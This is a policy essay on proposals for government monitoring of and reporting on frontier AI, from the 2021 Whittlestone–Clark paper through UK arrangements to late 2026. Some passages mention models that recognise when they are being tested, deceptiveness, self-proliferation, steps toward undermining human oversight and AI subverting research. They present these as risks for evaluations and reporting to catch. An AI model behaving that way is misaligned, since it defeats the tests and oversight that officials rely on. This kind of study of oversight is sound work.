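# Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone's UK information-sharing proposal and the case for governments monitoring AI

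## Why did Whittlestone and Clark argue in 2021 that governments should monitor AI?

In June 2023, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed that companies building the most advanced AI voluntarily send the British government information about their largest projects before, during and after training (*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*). Whittlestone and Jack Clark had made the general case for governments monitoring AI in 2021, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

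A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can apply or adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a developer (the 2023 texts often write "lab") is a company that trains frontier models. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to share information about compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in operations (FLOP). They also wanted the results of capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, including dangerous things its developer did not intend. The 2021 paper covers a wider range of AI, including face recognition, faked video, robotics and medical diagnosis, and little of it is about language models.

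### A shortage of information

Whittlestone and Clark traced many failures of AI policy to a lack of detailed and timely information. They gave four recent examples. Private companies such as Clearview AI had spread face recognition widely. New techniques had made video easier to fake. Vision and language systems already in use showed harmful biases. Whittlestone and Clark also said that recommendation systems on platforms such as YouTube and Facebook were radicalising people. Companies had put these technologies into mostly unregulated markets, and governments had reacted late.

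Governments use the inflation rate to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. For AI, they had no regular statistics and mostly convened experts when a problem arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) also took the close monitoring of other sectors as its model.

Monitoring looked feasible because AI researchers already measure their own progress. They compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as the image collection ImageNet, and post most of their papers openly. The technologies that surprised governments had been in research for well over a decade. Whittlestone and Clark also pointed to scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it, as a rough guide to systems nobody has built yet. They rightly claimed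 only a "high-level indication", since officials cannot predict from a smooth fall in error which particular skill will appear next.

### Measurement, monitoring and what to do with them

The proposal rests on a distinction between measurement and monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how well a system performs a task, whether it treats groups of people alike, or how fast companies are adopting a certain application. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. A government that monitors several fields at once can also compare them. If it found that AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, it could put money into defence.

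Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets and search tools, while paying universities or companies for some of the work. They argued that in-house staff would produce results policymakers could use and provide technical expertise to the rest of government.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor both AI systems already deployed in society and new capabilities still in research. Governments could test deployed systems for bias, robustness and possible misuse. To follow research, they could count papers by field (computer vision made up 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020) and track benchmark scores. They could also compare scores on ImageNet with scores on deliberately harder versions of it, to see whether systems were becoming more reliable or only better at the standard test. Where no good measure existed, as in robotics,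 governments could fund one.

Six uses follow in the paper:

- Regulators could check whether deployed systems obey the law, and keep checking, because companies go on updating them.
- Governments could rank products by fairness or computational efficiency, on the pattern of the American Energy Star label.
- Agreed measures would give impact assessments a common standard. Without government involvement, the authors warned, industry might "mark their own work".
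- Countries could compare their AI sectors with those of others.
- Funders could find fields that produce many papers and little progress, or much progress with little attention.
- Officials would get early warning of risks and opportunities.

Mulani and Whittlestone later built on the idea of monitoring AI for early warning. This use has the most demanding data requirements, because governments need the information before the AI system arrives.

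Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government would set up a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers, so they recommended small pilots, each tied to a policy need and to named officials who wanted the answer. One pilot would survey which people AI datasets represent and fund new data to fill the gaps. Another would run competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, and a third would track which actors control the talent, computing resources and data that AI progress depends on. Whittlestone and Clark left open which institution should do this work, with options ranging from an existing team to a new department.

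### Face recognition: from a single audit to a standing test

The paper's most developed example is bias in software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. (Whittlestone and Clark list five companies for the project.) Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing test sets and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a balanced set, on which the systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. IBM updated its system in response.

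In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a much larger test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. It also tested a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-one comparison, which is used to unlock phones and check passports, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter, although NIST did not study causes.

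Whittlestone and Clark classed both exercises as periodic audits. They wanted continuous results on deployed systems, so that officials could see which products fell below a known standard and companies would have a reason to fix them. To protect privacy, governments would use existing datasets instead of collecting new images of faces.

NIST has since come close to this, showing that continuous measurement is achievable. Developers may submit an algorithm for its ongoing tests as often as every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a regularly updated web page. For each algorithm, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the false-match rates for the best-served and worst-served groups and the ratio between them, at a setting where three comparisons in 100,000 produce a false match overall. But NIST tests the algorithms developers submit, not the finished products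 that police forces or airports buy, which Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor. The incentive they expected from measurement has also been weaker than they hoped, since differences between groups have persisted despite the publicity. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the benchmarks had new leaders but the same gaps between groups.

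### Compute, and the limit on privileged access

Whittlestone and Clark observed that language models trained with more compute have more potential for both benefit and harm. A government that knows where large amounts of compute are going therefore has an early idea of which companies will soon have powerful systems. Whittlestone and Clark estimated compute from published research papers.

A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it was trained on, and then by six. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Any civil servant could do this calculation from the published figures, but not when a developer withholds them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. Papers also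 tend to appear after training is over, so even when a paper includes both figures, governments learn about the model late.

Companies have since become less reliable about publishing information on their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave none in 2025.

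Whittlestone and Clark did not propose making developers hand over information they had not disclosed. In the paper's eighth footnote, they wrote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what a standard customer could expect. The footnote belongs to a question about how AI is spreading through society, but they ended it with a general statement that they were not advocating that governments meet their measurement objectives through access to companies' internal intellectual property. Elsewhere they allowed an exception for security, where some monitoring would rely on classified data and some could involve industry and government privately sharing confidential information about emerging threats.

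This restraint made the scheme easy to accept, since it needed no new powers over companies and, outside security, gave officials no trade secrets to protect. Clark's employer was among the companies that could keep their secrets. The restraint also limited the scheme to what developers chose to make public. Customers can test a model on sale, but they can't learn how much compute went into the next one or what the developer's staff found when they tested it for dangerous skills. Mulani and Whittlestone asked for that kind of information in 2023, which meant dropping the limit in the footnote, though they kept the sharing voluntary.

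### Three predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark ended their paper with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. These predictions can't be tested cleanly because governments adopted parts of the proposal. NIST kept testing facial recognition, and the UK created an AI Security Institute. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is still relevant to all three predictions.

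Whittlestone and Clark predicted that private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harms third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Later evidence supports the prediction about governments' tools, but does not prove that companies are deliberately exploiting the lack of measurement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI, and add that systematic data on how common and severe these are remain limited. They also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which suggests that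 these companies were not taking advantage of ignorance about the risks.

The prediction about information asymmetry has more numerical evidence behind it. Whittlestone and Clark expected the gap between companies and governments to widen, deployments to take policymakers by surprise, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" to follow. Wan and colleagues put the average transparency score at 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Part of the 2025 drop may be due to the revised indicators and added companies that year. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Google, for example, was late with the technical documents for its Gemini 2.5 model, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions scrutiny from British lawmakers over the company's public commitments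 to release them. Developers often keep key information proprietary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

These figures are indirect evidence for the predicted gap, because they describe what the public can see and a government may know more through private channels. Mulani and Whittlestone saw a "hasty and panicked approach to policymaking" after the launch of ChatGPT, though Whittlestone was judging her own forecast of hurried lawmaking. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described mostly voluntary practice and a few jurisdictions starting to legislate, which looks more like slowness than haste.

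Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that others would fill the information gap, most likely private companies funding measurement schemes that suit narrow commercial interests. Developers do supply much of the testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies evaluate their flagship models extensively but reveal little about their methods, and too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. They also found that only some companies let third parties assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests, which can inflate scores. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies and governments partly base highly consequential release decisions on evaluations, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

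Commercial interests have not taken over the whole field, however. The Transparency Index and the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, come mainly from university researchers. Clark was co-chairing the AI Index's steering committee when he returned, in *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), to the question of how governments could use the AI community's measures. Governments back the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the UK AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat. The report mainly synthesises existing research, though, and many of its references, marked with an asterisk, come from AI companies. The academics also depend on companies. Wan and colleagues asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies,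 much as Whittlestone and Clark had expected civil servants to do.

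## What did Mulani and Whittlestone propose in 2023, and what did the UK do?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing how much compute it had used or how it had designed the model, citing competition and safety. Mulani and Whittlestone observed that developers had until then published such details along with their large new models. They expected more secrecy as AI became more capable. They also thought the public might learn of new capabilities later than before, because developers were adding safety checks between finishing a model and announcing it.

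In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the British government described compute as much easier to assess than data or talent, and wrote that monitoring "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". In June, three leading developers pledged to give the government early access to their models. The same week, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal on its blog. Whittlestone had by then moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Mulani did not, and searches under his name found no other writing by him on AI regulation.

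### Why early access was not enough

When the proposal came out, nobody had settled how early access would work. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that it would give the government enough foresight even if it worked well, and they gave three reasons:

- Developers run some evaluations that the government lacked the staff or expertise to run itself.
- Officials cannot learn everything about a model by using it. The amount of compute behind it, for example, does not show in its answers.
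- A report can reach officials before training is complete, whereas early access gives them a finished model.

The point about timing has held up best. A government can hire people to run evaluations, as Britain soon did, but even the best testers can't start until there is a model to test.

Mulani and Whittlestone based the proposal on three rounds of interviews, first with AI policy researchers, then with officials at bodies including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Foreign Office and the competition authority, and finally with staff at frontier developers. They did not say how many people they interviewed or name the developers, so the interviews are not evidence that any company had agreed to take part. There were some public statements of goodwill, including one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he wanted government to have "much more insight into what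 companies like ours are doing".

### The training run report

The scheme was a voluntary pilot for a small number of new foundation models above some level of compute or general capability. Mulani and Whittlestone did not set that level. They thought the pilot's findings could later help standards bodies choose compute and capability levels for legal definitions.

For each model, the developer would write a training run report and keep adding to it. It would contain two kinds of information. On capability evaluations, the developer could give:

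- the model's intended uses, and its benchmark scores on the tasks it should perform;
- a full account of the evaluations and their results, including tests for harmful tendencies such as deceptiveness and for dangerous capabilities such as cyber-offence, weapon design and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself);
- the size and scope of the testing, who took part, and the safeguards in place during the tests.

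On compute, it could give:

- the number of operations and the training time, for example in GPU hours (one hour of work by one AI chip);
- the number and type of chips, and how the developer connected them;
- the physical location of the computers and the company providing them.

Officials could use the compute figures to judge how fast they needed to prepare for future models and estimate the effect on the climate. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that developers already held most of this information, because they have to budget for compute before training and were already testing their models.

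The developer would send the report before training, periodically during training, and before and after deployment, with more detail each time. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted at least a month's notice before training and another month's before deployment, if possible. Shortly before release, the developer could also let officials use the finished model, in line with the June pledge.

### An imaginary model, from plan to release

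Suppose a developer plans to train a model from 1 March to the end of May and release it on 1 October. Training will use 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million GPU hours. If each chip performs 125 trillion operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 60 times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

The developer sends its first report by 1 February. There is no model to test yet, so the report covers the intended uses, the planned compute, the chips and the data centre. Experts at the Office for Artificial Intelligence compare the compute with that of earlier models and advise security officials to expect a considerably more capable system in the autumn.

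In April the developer tests a partly trained version and finds that it discovers software flaws far more often than the company's previous model. The developer adds the result to the report. Within the limits agreed with the developer, the Office warns the officials responsible for cyber defence.

By 1 September the report contains the full test results and the final compute figures. The developer also gives the Office access to the model, and the Office's experts try it. After the release on 1 October, the developer updates the report again, for example with later test results.

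With early access alone, officials would have first encountered this model in September, seven months later than with the reports. But the scheme gave the Office no power to stop the training or delay the release, however alarming the April results were, and the developer could decide not to send those results.

### Who would read the reports

Mulani and Whittlestone chose the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, as the natural recipient. They also considered the Foundation Models Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million for AI safety, and a more independent body modelled on an existing partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The staff could be just one policy manager and two subject-matter experts. The experts might come on secondment from outside organisations, and the Centre for the Governance of AI offered to help with this.

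Only a few trusted members of the team would see unredacted reports. The Office and the developers would agree on rules for what officials could do with each piece of information and whom they could pass it to. These rules would be modelled on the Traffic Light Protocol, the colour labels that cyber security agencies use to show how widely a recipient may share information. Later, the government could build the rules into the software that held the reports.

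Other parts of government would mostly receive advice drawn from the reports. Standards bodies could use it to write technical standards, and regulators for guidance on transparency and industry practice. The National Security Council and the government's scientific advisers could use it to plan for misuse and accidents. Academic and other outside organisations could comment on the team's policy recommendations.

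Unlike Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan, the 2023 scheme would give officials unpublished company information, such as test results and the location of the computers training the next model. The government would therefore have to protect companies' secrets, and companies would have reason to worry about sharing them.

### The authors' own worries

Mulani and Whittlestone feared that information might leak to a developer's competitors or to people who would misuse it. They thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak, but that companies would not join unless the government took the risk seriously. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that companies may stop sharing information if a government institute mishandles their secrets and no law compels them to share. She advised against routinely passing test results on unreleased models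 to an international network of such institutes. Mulani and Whittlestone had hoped that their programme would eventually coordinate with foreign governments, and Thurnherr's advice would restrict what information it could give them.

Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that developers might avoid tests that could reveal a danger if they had to report the results to the government. They proposed giving companies specific assurances about how officials would use the information, and possibly some protection from legal liability. This is hard to reconcile with sending advice to regulators, because a promise strong enough to reassure a company could prevent a regulator from acting on a serious finding. They did not work out how far the assurances should go.

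Mulani and Whittlestone proposed voluntary reports to a single body because, as they warned in a footnote, mandatory or duplicate requests might reduce the amount and quality of what developers shared. Duplicate requests would clearly take up companies' time, but they gave no evidence that a legal duty would produce worse information. Researchers still disagree about compulsory reporting.

### The government's menu of October 2023

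Before the international AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, the UK government asked several leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including model reporting and information sharing. It also published a companion guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists greater government visibility into how companies develop and deploy frontier AI among the purposes of reporting. Mulani and Whittlestone had the same aim.

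Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to share information with one recipient, to spare them repeated requests, whereas the guide has companies share it with governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public, as appropriate to each. This information covers companies' internal processes, their safety and security incidents, and particular AI systems. The guide also differs in defining frontier AI by capability alone, without a compute threshold.

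The guide also includes a warning system based on risk. A developer would decide in advance what level of risk called for action, such as a significant increase in the danger of cyberattacks. When a model reached that level, the developer would inform the relevant authorities and describe its planned safeguards. It would inform them again before deployment, once it had put the safeguards in place and assessed the remaining risk. Officials would first hear about the imaginary model in April, when the tests went badly, rather than in February. But they would learn more about the company's plans than under Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, which did not ask developers to say how they would respond to a dangerous result.

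The UK government did not make any of this compulsory. It called the guide a potential menu and wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". Officials did not necessarily take the idea from Mulani and Whittlestone, despite the overlap. According to the guide, many leading companies had already committed to model reporting and information sharing in July 2023.

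### An institute that tests models

At the summit, the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates advanced AI models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is far larger than the team of three that Mulani and Whittlestone had in mind. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put the AI Safety Institute's funding at £400 million until the end of the decade. The AI Security Institute reported that it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world and tested several models before their release.

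The government can now run difficult evaluations itself through the institute, which largely removes one of Mulani and Whittlestone's objections to relying on access. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before deployment (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Some developers have also given the AI Security Institute more than the finished model. The institute said that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided in-depth access for its work on their security, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute in December 2025. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) described the memorandum's focus as foundational research on safety and security.

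Britain therefore has stronger testing than Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, but its arrangements focus on models that already exist. None of these agreements is known to include what would have been the proposal's earliest warning to the government, a report a month before training starts that gives the planned compute and the location of the computers.

Even access to finished models proved unreliable in 2026. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The reason seems to have been partly political. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), relaying a Telegraph report, said that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new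 models with the British institute before release, and that it had withdrawn the request by 11 October.

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed assurances and security rules to address reasons a company might hesitate to share information, but they did not consider that its home government might ask it to stop. A voluntary training run report would have been just as vulnerable to such a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

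### Legislation by December 2026

The government had planned to change this. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute described a planned bill that, according to media reports, would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length public body. Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, including promises to assess risks throughout a model's life and to set limits on the risk they would accept.

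The Tony Blair Institute supported binding duties to manage risks and report on them, but only for well-resourced developers. It wanted Parliament to leave thresholds and reporting formats to technical bodies, which could update them as AI changed. It also argued that the AI institute should not become a regulator, because it would then lose the trust that made companies cooperate. Mulani and Whittlestone kept their scheme voluntary for a similar reason, but under the Tony Blair Institute's plan a separate authority could still enforce the law.

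By late 2026 the government still lacked these powers. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They included the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, evidence of safety before release, controls on training and on companies' internal use of their models, and mandatory incident reporting. Incident reporting means notifying an authority after a defined safety or security event, whereas the proposed training run report would have been routine.

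The government is now pursuing this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by the end of November. In October, Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that ministers had proposed adding a clause to the bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it became law, the institute would no longer have to rely on companies' goodwill for access, though enforcing the clause against an American company could be difficult.

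On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office described the bill's main effects in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) without mentioning that clause. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and health, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A duty to report an attack on a data centre would not give officials information about which model a developer was training there.

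The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and called for an international agreement under which developers would disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers managed those risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The plan is broader than the 2023 proposal, but so far it is a set of principles with no agreed form, timetable or list of things to report.

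Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and asked what they were seeing in their own research. Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted officials to get some of this information routinely and in writing. But their list would have missed the development that most concerned Burnham. In a letter the Prime Minister read to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up their work. A training run report would have covered the new model's compute and test results, but not how much AI had contributed to building it. Mulani and Whittlestone expected the programme to add other types of information over time, and AI's contribution to building new models would now be an obvious one to include.

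## Should reporting to government be compulsory, and what should it contain?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with Whittlestone among its lead authors, called for governments to go further than the voluntary scheme she had proposed for Britain a month earlier. Its 24 authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), universities, think tanks and three companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft). Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

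GovAI published the UK proposal as Mulani and Whittlestone's view rather than its own. In a summary of the July paper for GovAI's website, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that readers might suspect the co-authors from companies of favouring industry, and called this suspicion "healthy".

### Three problems for regulators

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with highly capable foundation models that could threaten public safety. They included models not yet known to be dangerous, because many of their proposed measures had to begin before anyone knew. They described three problems: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

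A model's capabilities can be unexpected. Some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to appear suddenly as developers trained larger models, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release; for example, they found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

Deployment safety is difficult because users keep finding ways around a model's refusals. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on context the developer cannot see, such as whether a piece of persuasive writing is for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

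Proliferation is a problem because using a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted it publicly online. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

Rules that apply only where people use AI, such as in hospitals or police forces, would come too late for some of the worst risks. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to begin during development. They proposed three building blocks: safety standards, ways to make developers comply, and regulatory visibility, meaning a regulator's ability to learn what developers are building, how they are building it, and what risks it poses.

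### How a regulator could get the information

The paper lists four ways to increase visibility. A regulator could organise voluntary disclosure, as Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed, or make disclosure compulsory, as American securities law does with companies' annual and quarterly financial reports. It could audit developers against an established safety framework, or have others audit them. It could protect whistleblowers who take safety concerns to the authorities. Audits and whistleblowers matter even where reporting is compulsory, because developers write their own reports.

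Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to limit leaks by collecting only the information they clearly needed, setting rules on how long to keep it, and letting few staff see it.

Mulani and Whittlestone thought self-regulation would help to develop standards and auditing organisations, but would probably not be enough for frontier models. They offered little direct evidence for this, but argued that companies pursuing innovation can harm the rest of society, and that standards work only if companies follow them. A supervisory authority could demand information, inspect sites, and publicly name or fine companies that broke the rules.

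That month, four GovAI researchers made a more specific recommendation to the White House science office, again as their own view. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) said the US government should require developers to report training runs above a certain threshold. As a first step, the researchers suggested a voluntary pilot with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They cited Mulani and Whittlestone and kept the main features of that scheme, but meant the pilot to lead to a legal duty. They also wanted companies that sell computing power to verify the identity of their largest customers, which would let officials check what developers reported.

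Others also thought governments should start with visibility. Toner and Fist, from two American think tanks, held workshops in the summer of 2023 with supporters and sceptics of frontier regulation. They concluded that a register of advanced models was feasible straight away, but that most other requirements, including licences, were not yet ready. Fist had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

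### What should go in the report, and who should read it

*Frontier AI Regulation* says little about what the reports should contain. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) sorted the information into three categories and proposed recipients for each. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and the paper thanks Mulani, among others, for comments.

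| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, compute, training data, data centre locations, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

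Developers would receive information from other developers only if they contributed their own. Rivals could receive a damaging report with the developer's name removed, but government bodies with reliable security would see the name. Developers could also send different information to different agencies, such as reports on biological risks to a biosecurity agency.

The categories overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. It is therefore unclear whether competitors should learn about it. Kolt and colleagues also left open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk.

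Two later papers took up the question of timing. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed what companies could disclose before a training run begins. Like the training run report, his list includes the planned compute and the location of the computers. It adds:

- the expected start and end dates;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
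- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for danger during training;
- its security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Officials could check these items against one another. If the developer of the imaginary model described earlier reported 2 × 10²⁴ operations but reserved 20,000 chips for 90 days, officials would have good reason to ask what the extra capacity was for, because at the speed assumed there, those chips could perform about ten times as many operations. If the company named its testers in advance, officials could also check later whether it had used them.

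Belfield thought companies could publish some of this and give the rest only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security was adequate and share the details privately. Like Mulani and Whittlestone, he pointed out that companies would already have the information.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argued for tying reports to what developers find in their tests. They thought existing arrangements were vague and usually informed governments too late. They proposed dividing each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have first, and arranging these in zones that lead up to a red line. For example, a model must be able to reason about people having power over it before it can reason about undermining human oversight. Developers would tell a government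 AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as they found it, and the institute would tighten its security as the findings came closer to the red line.

This would warn officials earlier than a rule that applied only at the red line. But it depends on researchers knowing the steps to a dangerous capability, and the first problem Anderljung and colleagues describe is that capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. A developer's tests could miss a precursor, or a model could reach the same result through steps nobody had identified. Pistillo and Stix also wanted institutes in different countries to exchange these findings, provided the recipient was secure enough. Thurnherr was later more cautious, advising against routinely sharing test results on unreleased models.

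### Reporting on AI that builds AI

None of these lists was designed to show how far AI had taken over AI research. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed ways to measure this. They recommended that governments set up confidential reporting on four things:

- companies' use of AI in high-stakes decisions;
- incidents in which AI systems subverted the research process;
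- how companies divide their compute between uses;
- how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of staff.

Governments might receive only totals for the whole industry. That would protect companies' secrets, but it could also hide one company pulling far ahead.

Chan, Winter and colleagues went further in September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they wanted policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover the share of research done by AI, how staff oversaw that AI, how fast algorithms were improving, and any incidents. Some companies already published such figures. Anthropic, for example, had reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. But Chan, Winter and colleagues found voluntary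 reporting incomplete and uneven. Their co-author Jack Clark had written with Whittlestone in 2021 that governments would not seek privileged access to corporate information.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, preferred to make most of this information public. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would reserve only some particularly sensitive material for the US government. They argued that most leading companies probably already knew the industry-wide technical facts, so publishing them would tell those companies little new. But they opposed a legal duty to disclose the science of AI progress or how far a company had automated its research. They would limit compulsory disclosure to risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave, and would also protect whistleblowers. Publication would let many more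 experts study the figures, but without a legal duty a company could stop publishing just as its research began to accelerate.

### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Mulani and Whittlestone warned that mandatory requests might lead developers to share less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since made a similar argument. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

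The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority after an event, and the law usually requires it. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It also warns that a broad duty to report incidents could make serious ones harder to notice and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

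The distinction is useful for near misses and uncertain signs of danger, which are hard to define in law. But it leaves little room for reports that are both routine and compulsory, as American companies' quarterly financial reports are and a compulsory training run report would be. The Forum's members also have an interest in keeping routine sharing voluntary. They agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum said this had improved safety at member companies. In May 2026, however, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

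Kolt and colleagues shared Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that developers might test less rigorously if they had to report the results. The worry is reasonable for test results, but it doesn't apply to compute, dates or data centre locations, which a company has to know to train a model. Governments could make reporting those facts compulsory without giving companies a reason to test less.

One option is to require developers to run tests as well as report the results. Anderljung and colleagues included tests for dangerous capabilities and scrutiny by outside experts in their proposed safety standards. In 2023 there was no agreed set of tests to write into law, so Toner and Fist suggested first making developers report whatever tests they ran. Kolt and colleagues would combine the liability protection that Mulani and Whittlestone had suggested with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting,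 which would make it safer for a company to report a bad result than to hide it.

Compulsion also helps with another problem Kolt and colleagues identified, which is that a developer may not want to risk reporting unless its competitors do too. For a voluntary scheme, they suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. But a reluctant company could avoid the deposit by not joining.

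### Should the duty depend on the model or the company?

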